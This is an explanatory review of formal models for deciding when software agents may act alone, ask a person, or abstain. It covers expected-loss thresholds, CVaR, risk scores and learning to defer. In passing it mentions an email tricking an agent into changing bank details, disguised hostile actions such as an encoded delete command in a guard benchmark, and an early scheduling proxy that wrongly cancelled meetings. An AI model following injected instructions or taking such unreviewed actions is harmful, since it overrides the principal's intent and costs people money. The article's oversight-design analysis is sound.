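# Formal models for deciding how much authority to give autonomous software agents, weighted by risk

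## What a delegation rule decides and what it needs to know

A delegation rule sets out when a software agent may act alone, when it must first ask a person, and when it must not act at all. A software agent is a program that chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out, for example by sending an email, placing an order or changing a record. The principal is whoever gives the agent its work, usually a person or a company but sometimes another agent. Most agents in use now run on large language models, but the question of how much a program should decide for itself is much older than those models, as is some of the mathematics used to study it.

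Firms control how much authority human staff have through job descriptions, spending limits and second signatures. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that this kind of control does not transfer directly to software. An agent chooses actions, makes intermediate plans, delegates work to others and keeps acting while its surroundings change, so permissions fixed in advance suit it poorly.

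Formally, a delegation rule is a function that takes what the principal knows about a proposed action, the agent and the possible human reviewers, and returns a decision. One such decision is to escalate, which means holding the action until a person has reviewed it.

### Permission and authority

An online shop might use an agent to pay refunds, order stock and maintain the list of suppliers. The agent needs log-ins for each of these jobs, and they determine its permission, meaning what it is technically able to do. Its authority is what it may decide alone, which can easily differ from its permission. For example, an agent that can edit supplier records can also change the bank account the shop uses to pay a supplier, and the owner may well want a person to check every such change.

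The distinction between capability and authority goes by several names. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, calls authority "permission". A machine may be able to give medication without having the authority to do so in a clinic. The same robot that runs a warehouse unsupervised may deserve less freedom in a care home. The scheme also requires more evidence at each higher level of autonomy, because a highly autonomous system can do widespread harm before anyone can intervene.

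A delegation rule also needs a definition of an action. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes an action by six components: the operation, its object, the content, the acting role, the tool and the time. "Notify the customer" may mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or requesting approval for it, and the same text can be harmless as a draft but forbidden as a sent email. The words an agent produces are therefore not enough to decide whether an action should be allowed. Armesto and Kolb also caution that "authorized" means only that an action complies with an explicit policy, which may itself be a bad one.

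Users also care about the distinction between the limits on an agent and the request it is working on. An agent can stay within its authority and still do something nobody wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of the permissions software practitioners give to AI assistants, concludes that a permission system should keep limits and requests separate.

### Three forms of output

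The simplest kind of rule is a set of allowed actions, which Armesto and Kolb call a delegation envelope. An action belongs to the envelope when four conditions all hold: the agent understands the task correctly, it relies on admissible evidence, it uses a permitted method, and the institution allows the agent's role to take that action. The agent acts if the action is inside the envelope, asks if it is at the boundary, and escalates or abstains if it is outside.

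Their example is an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting has moved. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than a declared cap (200 in the example). Within those limits, it can hold a fare and draft a notification. It asks if the increase comes close to the cap, and it needs approval to buy a ticket or change an international itinerary. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) similarly divides actions into those the agent executes without review (reading data, computations that use few resources), those it proposes for a person to approve (an order with discrepancies flagged), and those it may never take, whatever its instructions (irreversible high-stakes changes).

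A threshold rule works with a score and one or more cut-offs in place of a list. The score can be the agent's confidence or the loss to expect from an error, and the cut-offs sort actions into act, ask or refuse. Armesto and Kolb have a version of this too. Write L for severity, the loss if the action is wrong. The agent may then act alone if

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ θ(L),

where θ, the required confidence, never falls as L rises. A reversible formatting change can pass with modest confidence, while a medical recommendation or a production deployment needs far more. What the formula lacks is a value for θ. Armesto and Kolb present their work as a conceptual framework and a research agenda, and they have not tested it; the costs of errors and reviews are one place from which a cut-off can come.

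The remaining form of output is a degree of authority, a number a between 0 and 1. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) defines a delegation policy as a function that takes a task and a state and returns a probability distribution over pairs of a sub-agent and a value of a. At a = 0 the sub-agent only makes a recommendation, and at a = 1 it acts without review. For values in between, the system blends the sub-agent's action with a baseline action, such as one that a person has specified.

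For a stock order, the blend is a weighted average. If the agent proposes 500 units and the standing order is for 300, then a = 0.5 gives 400. Bank account numbers cannot be averaged, so a fraction of authority needs another interpretation for yes-or-no actions. The scale also cannot represent refusal, since the agent may still recommend the action even at a = 0. *Safe Bilevel Delegation* handles refusal with a separate set of safe decisions, which would encode contraindications in medicine and concentration limits in finance. The method learns to stay inside that set, but someone else has to define it. A working rule may well need more than one of the three forms.

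### Where the models come from

Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) argued in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* that one of the main notions of an agent is already based on acting on somebody's behalf, and that autonomy should be based on kinds and levels of delegation. A year later, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, they restated the theory with an operator, Delegates(A B τ), in which a client A delegates a task τ to a contractor B. The task pairs an action with the state of the world it should produce. In weak delegation, A relies on something B will do anyway, and B need not know. Strict delegation requires an agreement. The task may be closed, with every step specified, or open, so that B has to find the plan. Castelfranchi later pointed out in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents* that this notion is broad,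 and that delegating in organisations also means empowering someone and passing on responsibility. Rules for AI agents concern this narrower, organisational sense.

Authority becomes a problem when delegation is open. Falcone and Castelfranchi thought open delegation was unavoidable because the client often lacks the local and current knowledge to specify everything. They also recognized that the more an agent solves problems for itself, the more likely it is to deliver something other than what the client expected. They treated checking as a separate decision, in which the client can check the result, leave the check to the contractor, give it to a third party or do without. Their check comes after the action, whereas escalation puts it before. Their analysis is qualitative and doesn't give a principal a way to choose among these arrangements.

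Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research approached the matter through decision theory. In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a program that read the email a user had opened and offered to make a calendar appointment from it. A text classifier, trained at first on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability q that the user wanted this. The expected utility of acting is then

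q × u(act, wanted) + (1 − q) × u(act, unwanted),

and a matching expression holds for doing nothing. Plotted against q, the two are straight lines, and they cross at the probability above which acting is better. Asking the user adds another line. A needless question usually annoys less than a needless action, and a question before a welcome action is usually worse than the action at once, so asking tends to win in the middle. Two thresholds result. LookOut did nothing at low q, asked at intermediate q and acted at high q.

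The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted window is more disruptive when the user is deep in other work, so the program needs a higher q before it acts. LookOut also let users set the thresholds by hand, and Horvitz remarked that anyone who does so implicitly assumes some set of utilities. Similarly, a shop owner who says "ask me about anything over $500" has implicitly weighed the harm of errors against that of interruptions.

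Horvitz's rule makes a single choice and largely assumes that the user is there to answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a system in which that assumption failed. The system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software proxy that rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and found presenters. The first version learned from its user when to decide for itself and when to hand the decision over. After handing a decision over, it waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the proxy decided for itself. One proxy wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another, which had over-generalised from its training examples, cancelled a meeting with the division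 director, and a third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the one-off choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers. H(5)A means: give the human five minutes, then let the agent decide. The expected utility of this strategy is

∫₀⁵ P(t) [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + Pr(no answer by minute 5) × [Q_A(5) − W(5)],

where P(t) is the probability density of an answer at minute t, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the cost of having kept everyone waiting until t. H(5)A is in effect the rule that cancelled the research meeting, so the notation alone cures nothing. The improvement came from comparing it with other sequences, including some in which the agent first buys time, say by postponing the meeting once by a sensible amount. In experiments the agent decided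 more often on its own as the cost of handing over went up. The builders report that the revised system made many thousands of decisions over several months, and consistently sensible ones, though that is their own verdict on a tool for one research group. Users still wanted some guarantees, and the researchers added hard constraints that forbid or require particular actions: a set of allowed actions again, laid over the optimisation.

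### What goes into the rule

Horvitz's rule requires a probability and a few utilities. A rule for an agent with a wider range of jobs requires more information. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, gives the fullest list, with eleven features of a task: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much sensitive background the task needs) and subjectivity.

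Criticality is how severe the consequences of failure are. Reversibility is how fully someone can undo the effects. An agent can throw away a drafted email, but it cannot take back a financial trade or an email sent outside the firm. Verifiability is how hard and costly it is to check the result. A mathematical proof or a piece of code with formal checks scores high, while open-ended research scores low. A task that scores low needs either a more trusted agent or expensive oversight. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly based their decisions on scope, risk, task and environment, and wanted to know whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened.

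Tomašev and colleagues do say whether the features should raise or lower an agent's authority. They would give agents standing permissions for routine tasks with low criticality and high reversibility. In health care or critical infrastructure, they would grant access only for the duration of the task and, where appropriate, only after a person has approved. They would cap the value of transactions for agents with a poor record. But the framework is conceptual and does not specify the function that turns eleven features into an amount of authority. In the shop, a refund is hard to get back, but it is small. A clerk can reverse a change of bank details in seconds, but perhaps not before a large payment has gone to the wrong account. The owner cannot work out from a list of features how much reversibility makes up for how much criticality.

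Most formal models avoid this problem by reducing the list to a few quantities. These include the severity L and the error probability p, which is the chance that the agent's action is wrong. Risk combines the two, and its simplest measure is the expected loss, p × L. Two kinds of uncertainty affect p. Case uncertainty is what the principal does not know about the situation but the agent may know, such as whether the customer really sent the shoes back. Agent uncertainty is what the principal does not know about the agent's competence or aims, such as how often it misreads a returns form.

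The function also depends on the reviewers' catch rate r, which is the share of wrong actions they stop or correct, and on the number of reviews they can do properly in a day. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) mention in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that the restaurant-booking firm OpenTable can already adjust the escalation thresholds of its customer-service agents when staff are short.

### The shop in numbers

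The shop's agent handles 1,000 actions a day, which fall into three kinds. Within each kind, every action has the same p and the same L. The figures are invented.

| Action | Number a day | Error probability (p) | Severity (L) | Value of each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund | 800 | 1% | $40 | $10 |
| Supplier order | 180 | 3% | $2,000 | $100 |
| Change of a supplier's bank details | 20 | 2% | $50,000 | $400 |

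A wrong refund goes to someone with no claim to it, a wrong order brings in stock the shop cannot sell, and a wrong change of bank details sends the next payments to a stranger. The agent can escalate any of these actions to a member of staff before it goes through. A review takes five minutes, costs $5 and catches 80% of errors (r = 0.8). If the reviewer misses an error, the shop bears the full loss. The shop earns the value of an action whenever it goes ahead, whether or not a review has corrected an error in it. If the agent does not take an action, the shop earns and loses nothing from it.

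## Scoring the risk and the uncertainty of an action

In the shop, the expected loss p × L is $0.40 for a small refund, $60 for a supplier order and $1,000 for a change of bank details. All three are in dollars, so the owner can compare them or add them up over a day.

### What an average leaves out

An average does not show how the possible losses are spread. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $50,000 has the same expected loss as a certain fee of $50, but few owners would call the two equally risky. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that anyone would be happy to ride in a self-driving car after being told that, on average, it does not crash. Planning for the worst case is no better, because a car that must never crash could not be driven at all.

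Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between these extremes. It is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the 1-in-1,000 gamble, the worst 1% of outcomes contains the $50,000 loss one time in ten and no loss otherwise, so CVaR at 1% is $5,000. For the fee it is $50. Formally, let VaR_τ, the value at risk, be the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most τ. Then

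CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_τ dτ.

At α = 1 this is the expected loss, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst case.

Many actions either go right at no loss or go wrong at a loss of L. For these the formula reduces to

CVaR_α = L × min(1, p/α),

which has some awkward consequences. At α = 1%, each of the shop's actions scores its full severity ($40, $2,000 and $50,000), because none has an error probability below 1%. Halving the error rate on supplier orders would leave their score unchanged. And where p is below α, CVaR ranks actions exactly as expected loss does. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $50,000 and a 1-in-200 chance of losing $10,000 both score $5,000 at the 1% level. The owner could tell them apart at α = 0.1%, but nothing in the definition recommends one α over another.

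CVaR is more informative about a day's work than about a single action. The agent makes 20 changes of bank details a day, with an expected total loss of $20,000. If the errors are independent, the worst 1% of days cost about $139,000 on average. If one misread instruction would spoil all 20 changes, those days cost $1 million on average, although the expected loss is the same. An agent that runs on one model with one set of instructions may well repeat its mistakes, so assuming independence could understate the risk.

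### What a risk measure should satisfy

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties for measures of financial risk and called a measure with all four "coherent". Here ρ(Z) denotes the risk of an uncertain loss Z.

- Monotonicity: if Z is no larger than Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost c adds c to the risk, so ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c.
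- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by b ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by b.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′).

Majumdar and Pavone argue for these properties in robotics by imagining a certification agency. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the robot's costs, and ρ(Z) is the size of the deposit. A robot that costs more in all circumstances cannot need a smaller deposit. Adding a fixed charge to the costs raises the deposit by the same amount. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies the figure by 100. Two robots together need a deposit no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails. They also add two further axioms. Combining two losses that always rise and fall together earns no discount, and losses with the same distribution need the same deposit.

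Expected loss, CVaR and the worst case satisfy all six axioms, so choosing between them requires other grounds, but some popular measures fail the axioms. Value at risk fails subadditivity, and at the 1% level it puts the risk of the 1-in-1,000 gamble at zero. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, a robot guided by value at risk at the 30% level prefers possible costs of 1, 1.99 and 10,000,000,000 to costs of 1, 2 and 3, although the largest cost has a 20% chance in either case. Adding the variance to the mean is also flawed. With four equally likely outcomes, it rates costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 as less risky than costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 because they vary less. Bank regulators acted on the distinction in 2014, when the Basel Committee replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

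Coherent measures are also useful when p is itself a guess. Every coherent measure equals the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. For a loss that either happens or doesn't, CVaR at α = 1% is the highest expected loss if the true error probability can be up to 100 times the estimate. A principal who knows little about an agent's competence can therefore use α as a crude allowance for agent uncertainty.

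Subadditivity is the most debatable of the axioms, and Majumdar and Pavone question it for low-level control. A humanoid robot cannot keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target as two separate jobs, so it is unclear what separate deposits for them would mean. Software agents raise a different problem. An agent that only reads customers' emails and an agent that only edits bank details may each be fairly safe, but an email can trick an agent that does both into changing an account. The combined agent's loss is then not the sum of the two original losses, so the axiom still holds, but the owner cannot use it to justify scoring the jobs separately and adding the results.

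Tail measures can also be inconsistent over time. Majumdar and Pavone describe a plan whose CVaR is acceptable in both states the robot could reach after one step, yet unacceptable before that step. An agent that used CVaR this way would refuse a job that it would certainly find acceptable one step later. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the measure one step at a time, so that each step's risk includes the measured risk of the next. This removes the inconsistency, but the result, roughly a tail risk of tail risks, is harder to interpret than the CVaR of the total.

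### Putting oversight into the score

Neither p × L nor its tail version allows for the chance that somebody stops a wrong action in time. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, insert this as a separate factor:

expected loss = p × Pr(harm, given an error and the level of automation) × L.

In the shop, the middle factor is 1 without review and 1 − r = 0.2 with review, so reviewing a change of bank details cuts its expected loss from $1,000 to $200. The formula assumes that the level of automation does not affect p, but Srivastava and Sah acknowledge exceptions, for example if firms test their most automated systems more rigorously.

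The level of automation runs from 0 to 1 and is the maximum of three numbers. The first, decision authority, is 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves and 1 if the system decides. The other two measure how hard the system is to override and how slowly anyone detects a failure. Srivastava and Sah use the maximum because a weakness in any one of the three can lead to unchecked harm.

Their worked example is a lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month, with an error probability of 3% and a severity of $50,000. At an automation level of 0.9, they assume that 85% of errors cause harm, which gives an expected loss of $1,275 per application, or $1.275 million a month. At a level of 0.1, they assume that 15% do, and the monthly loss falls to $225,000. If the extra oversight costs $100,000 a month, the lender saves a net $950,000 a month.

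The saving depends entirely on the two assumed percentages. Srivastava and Sah have no data on how harm rises with automation and leave that question to a future study of more than 500 incidents. Their examples also don't follow their definition. Under that definition, a fully automated lender should score 1, because the system decides, and a lender whose staff approve the larger loans should score at least 0.5.

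Their other case is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. Srivastava and Sah treat the actual loss as an expected loss, divide it by 0.9 times an assumed maximum exposure of $500 million, and infer that the release had a 98% chance of failing. A single loss cannot support that inference, because the same loss could have occurred whether failure was almost certain or very unlikely.

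The maximum is right for part of the problem. Stopping a bad action halfway requires both noticing it and having a way to stop it, and an average or a sum of the two scores would wrongly let a fast alarm make up for a missing stop button. Prior approval works differently, because it can prevent the harm by itself. An error gets through only if the reviewer misses it and the later stop also fails, so the chances multiply. Suppose the reviewer misses 20% of errors and the later stop fails half the time. If the two failures are independent, 10% of errors get through, whereas the maximum gives 50%. The maximum also scores every agent that decides alone at 1, however good its alarms and stop buttons are, so improving them does not lower the score.

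### Multiplying and adding scores without units

Many organisations lack the data for dollar figures and use point scales instead. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose one for the inventories in which banks register their models. It rates a whole agent, where expected loss rates a single action:

score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools.

Impact runs from 1, for an agent that only looks things up, to 10, for one that can write directly to a trading or credit system with no human confirmation. Autonomy has five levels:

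1. A person approves every action.
2. A person may intervene before a time limit runs out.
3. A person reviews the logs daily.
4. People see only the exceptions.
5. Nobody reviews individual actions.

Each tool adds points to the last term: 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones. This term is capped at 20, so the highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more belong to Tier 1, those that score at least 15.2 to Tier 2 and the rest to Tier 3. The tier determines how much testing an agent must pass before it runs.

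The cap on tool points addresses a weakness of plain sums, in which many small items can outweigh a serious one. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of a document indexer with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Adding impact × autonomy to its tool points gives 32, a higher score than three of their Tier 2 agents would get. With the weights and the cap, it scores 9.2, which puts it in Tier 3. But the cap also removes differences in severity. Sixty tools that read internal data and eight that make irreversible changes both count as 20, although they would earn 30 and 40 points without the cap. On tool points alone, the indexer outscores the agent that executes trades by 20 to 13.

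Narayanan and Nagaraj claim to prove that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, because tools contribute at most 8 points and Tier 2 requires 15.2. That holds only for an agent with few points from other factors. An agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3 scores 12.6 before its tools are counted, and 13 tools that read internal data would lift it into Tier 2. In their inventory of 17 agents, seven would drop a tier without the tool term. The inventory is invented, so it can test the arithmetic but not whether agents with high scores do more harm.

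Multiplying impact by autonomy assumes more about the scales than the cap does. The product p × L makes sense because $2,000 is 50 times $40, and 2% is twice 1%. Points on an ordinal scale only give an order, so an impact of 10 is not five times an impact of 2 in any defined sense. An agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3 scores 21, while one with an impact of 6 and an autonomy of 4 scores 24 and seems riskier. But if each extra point of impact doubles the possible loss, the products become 2⁷ × 3 = 384 and 2⁶ × 4 = 256, and the order reverses. The highest severity in the shop is 1,250 times the lowest, but scores on a ten-point scale can differ by a factor of 10 at most. The score also counts human oversight twice, because the definition of the highest impact already includes the absence of human confirmation.

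Taking the maximum of ordinal scores is less fragile because it doesn't rely on ratios between scores. It does require the levels to match across scales, so that a 4 for autonomy is as bad as a 4 for impact. If they don't match, two agents can be compared safely only when one scores at least as high as the other on every scale.

### Rare, unpredictable or expensive

Firms often have long records of how people did a job before any agent took it over. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, use such records to decide where an agent may act alone. Their gate escalates a step if the situation is rare in the records, the next step is hard to predict, or a lot of money is at stake.

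They apply the gate to a public log of purchases at a multinational company, with 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. Each case follows a purchase from order to payment. A situation combines the current activity, the type of item, whether the invoice has to match a goods receipt, the value band, and whether a person or a system acted. This produces 668 situations, and the gate treats one as rare if it occurs fewer than 50 times.

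The measure of unpredictability is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ,

where qᵢ is the share of past cases in which step i came next. One certain next step gives 0 bits, two equally likely steps give 1 bit and four give 2. Entropy was highest where staff changed an approval, at 3.19 bits.

To score the money at stake, the gate divides the logarithm of a situation's average value by the highest such logarithm in the log. It escalates any step that scores above 0.6. This threshold is much stricter than it looks, because if the most valuable situation averages $1 million, a score of 0.6 corresponds to about $4,000. The dollar cut-off also rises whenever a situation more valuable than any other enters the log, and an agent could lower its score by splitting a large order. Pal and Bhattacharya say that a real deployment should account for the cost of errors and compliance more directly.

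With an entropy limit of 2 bits, 72.2% of steps could run without a person, but only 49.6% of cases could run alone from start to finish. At 1.5 bits, the shares were 53.3% and 7.1%. Some gap is inevitable because a single escalation brings a person into the case. If each step passed independently with a chance of 72.2%, only about 20% of cases with five decisions would run alone. The actual share is higher because hard steps cluster in the same cases. The share of cases falls steeply at 1.5 bits because of a few common decision points, such as creating an order item or recording an invoice. In the most recent fifth of the cases, 33 situations with an entropy between 1.5 and 2 bits made up 13.4% of decisions but appeared in 69.1% of cases. Reporting only the share of automated steps can therefore greatly overstate how much work no longer involves a firm's staff.

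Pal and Bhattacharya then simulated an agent that learned from the earliest 80% of cases. Whenever the gate let it act, the agent chose the step that had been most common. They counted a step as correct if it matched what actually happened in the remaining cases.

| Entropy limit | Unreviewed steps that were correct | Cases finished alone with every step correct | Cases with no wrong step, if people handle escalations correctly | Escalations per case |
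|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 68.4% | 3.3% | 55.6% | 3.02 |
| 2 bits | 63.7% | 16.1% | 49.6% | 2.26 |
| 2.25 bits | 61.5% | 23.1% | 45.2% | 1.90 |

With an entropy limit of 2 bits, the agent was wrong on more than a third of the steps that the gate let through. This is partly because four equally likely next steps have an entropy of exactly 2 bits, so they pass, and an agent that picks one of them will be wrong three times in four. The share of past cases with the most common next step is a more direct estimate of 1 − p. It predicted an accuracy of 67.5% at this limit, and across all limits it was off by 3.4 percentage points on average.

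These error rates probably overstate how often a capable agent would make mistakes. The simulated agent was a frequency table, not a language model, and a step that differs from the log may still be correct, since two steps may be acceptable in either order. The log may also contain human errors, which the agent gets credit for copying. Rarity and entropy measure how varied past practice was, which is evidence of how uncertain a case is but little evidence of a particular agent's competence.

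The gate also counts how often a situation has occurred but not how often the next step has followed it. Only 4.6% of the recorded work took place in situations with fewer than 1,000 examples, but 12.5% of transitions were combinations of situation and next step that occurred fewer than 1,000 times. Pal and Bhattacharya themselves conclude that support for the step matters more than support for the situation. Because any one condition is enough to escalate, the gate also behaves like a maximum, so it would send a $5 refund on a new product to a person just as it would a large payment.

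### Disagreement over what is risky

All these scores rest on the assumption that people can agree on which actions are dangerous. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assembled 125 actions by coding agents and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The set deliberately consists mostly of hard cases, including 23 disguised or hostile actions, such as an encoded delete command, and 12 that look alarming but are harmless, such as deleting a folder the agent can easily recreate.

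Three reviewers then labelled the same actions. They were personas of a language model, not people: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers each call 70% of actions safe and the rest dangerous. They would agree on 58% by chance, so if they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two reviewers.

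The cautious and compliance personas agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.71. The pragmatic persona agreed less with both, with a kappa of 0.42 with the cautious persona and 0.47 with the compliance one. It labelled 87 actions safe, while the cautious persona labelled 45 safe. The personas' majority verdict matched Turan's own labels 74% of the time. The experiment is weak evidence for Turan's conclusion that such actions have no single correct label, because the personas were instructed to take different attitudes to risk. It does show how much a change of attitude can alter the labels given to the same actions.

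Turan also tested a guard that gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, scored the rest. Actions that scored below a cut-off ran without review, and the guard escalated the others. It escalated 88% of the safe actions with a cut-off of 10, and 26% with a cut-off of 35. To let no dangerous action through, it had to escalate nearly all the safe ones too.

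The area under the risk-coverage curve summarizes performance across all cut-offs. Coverage is the share of actions that run without review, and risk is the share of those that are dangerous. A lower area is better, and the guard's was 0.374. Because 83 of the 125 actions count as dangerous, a score that sorted them at random would have an area of about 0.66, and a perfect score would have one of about 0.30. So by Turan's labels, the guard ranked most actions sensibly but failed on the few dangerous ones that it scored very low. Sonnet, a stronger model, reduced the area only to 0.351, and Turan thinks this difference may be smaller than the uncertainty in the labels.

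To choose a cut-off, Turan assigned a penalty of 50 to running an action that should have been blocked, 5 to running one that needed approval and 1 to escalating a safe one. With Haiku's scores, escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty. Turan notes that the 50 was a chosen value and that a less extreme ratio would have moved the cut-off with the lowest penalty.

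## Setting the threshold for acting without approval

Turan had to choose the penalties that determined the guard's best cut-off, but an owner who can estimate what errors and reviews cost can calculate a cut-off from those estimates. This calculation assumes that a reviewer is always available, which is often untrue.

If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is pL. If a person reviews the action first, the shop pays c for the review and still bears the errors the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + (1 − r)pL. Acting alone is at least as good when

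pL ≤ c + (1 − r)pL, that is, when pL ≤ c/r.

A review prevents an expected loss of rpL, so it is worth having only if rpL exceeds c, which means pL must exceed c/r. In the shop, c/r is 5/0.8 = $6.25. A small refund has an expected loss of $0.40, so the agent should pay it without asking. A supplier order and a change of bank details have expected losses of $60 and $1,000, far above the cut-off, so they need a review.

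*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar rule for the share of an agent's actions that should run without review. If every unreviewed action carries the same expected harm, people should review every action when that harm exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. But if errors feed into later actions, total harm grows faster than the share of unreviewed actions, and it can be best to review only some actions, even when a single error costs less than a review. In the shop, one wrong entry in the supplier list could spoil every order that relies on it. The $6.25 cut-off accounts for these further losses only if the owner includes them in L.

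### When the action should not happen at all

The agent can also leave the action undone, which has a value of zero. Comparing all three options requires the value of the action, v. Acting without review is worth v − pL on average, and acting after a review is worth v − c − (1 − r)pL on average.

| Action | Act alone | Review first | Do not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund | $9.60 | $4.92 | $0 |
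| Supplier order | $40 | $83 | $0 |
| Change of a supplier's bank details | −$600 | $195 | $0 |

Having the agent change bank details is worthwhile only with a reviewer, and only while pL stays below (v − c)/(1 − r). This second cut-off is $1,975, which corresponds to an error probability of 3.95%. If the agent's error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the shop should stop using it for these changes, even with a review.

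The first cut-off rises when reviewers catch fewer errors, because each review is then worth less, but this does not always give the agent more freedom. If reviewers caught only half of the errors in bank details, a reviewed change would lose $105 on average and an unreviewed one would still lose $600, so the best choice would be not to act.

The middle band disappears for actions worth less than c/r. In the shop, a $5 review is never worthwhile for an action worth $6, so the agent should take the action if its expected loss is below $6 and otherwise drop it.

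These figures leave out the cost of reviewers blocking correct actions. If a reviewer wrongly stopped 5% of correct supplier orders, each review would cost the shop another $4.85 in lost value, almost as much as the reviewer's time. Orders would still need a review, but the first cut-off for them would rise to about $12.

### The confidence an agent needs

Dividing by L turns the first cut-off into a required level of confidence. The agent may act alone if

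1 − p ≥ 1 − c/(rL).

The required accuracy is about 84.4% for a loss of $40, 99.69% for $2,000, and 99.9875%, or one error in 8,000, for $50,000. The agent's error rate would have to fall to about a tenth of the present figure before it could place orders alone, and to 1/160 before it could change bank details alone.

A rule of this form dates from 1970, when Chow studied classifiers that may reject a case instead of labelling it. If a wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs d, the classifier should reject a case whenever the probability of its best label is at most 1 − d. In the shop, d is c/(rL), which is 0.156 for a refund and 0.000125 for a change of bank details, so the shop needs more than one value of d. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of the rule in which the cost of rejection can vary by case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove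 the corresponding result for agents built on language models. If the agent's confidence is accurate, the best confidence cut-off is 1 minus the ratio of review cost to error cost. They assume that the human is always right, which means r = 1 and would make the shop's cut-off $5.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of the cut-off a case falls on. If the cut-off is 80%, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore overstates what the rule needs when it objects that the rule is optimal only for someone who knows the probabilities exactly, which is impossible in practice.

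### Learning when to defer

Learning to defer builds on this by training a model to choose between its own answer and an expert's, instead of estimating a probability and comparing it with a cut-off. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) have the model score each possible label and a "defer" option, then select the option with the highest score. The true loss from these choices jumps from one value to another, so standard training methods cannot minimise it directly. Mozannar and Sontag minimise a smooth substitute and prove that its ideal solution also minimises the true loss.

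In the simplest version, the cost of deferring is 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 otherwise. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a more general cost, α × (1 if the expert is wrong) + β. Here α corresponds to severity and β to the review fee, so the formula has the same form as the shop's review cost. When several experts each charge a fee, the best choice is the one with the lowest expected cost, as *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) sets out. Suppose the shop could also call an accountant who charges $40 and catches 95% of errors. The accountant would be the better reviewer for bank details ($90 against $205 in expected cost) but not for orders ($43 against $17).

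*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) distinguishes single-stage training, which trains the model and the decision to defer together, from two-stage training, which leaves an existing model unchanged and trains only the decision to defer. The two-stage version suits an organization that rents its language model and cannot retrain it. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) takes a related approach in content moderation. A second model estimates whether the language model's verdict is right, and a cut-off on that estimate determines whether to trust the verdict. The cut-off is set using labelled examples kept out of training, with reviewers' time priced at their hourly rate.

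A model trained to defer has the costs built into it, which is a drawback when they change. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) recommends learning the probability of success separately and applying the costs afterwards. Then, if the review fee goes up, only the cut-off needs recalculating. This design seems more practical for an agent whose possible losses run from $40 to $50,000.

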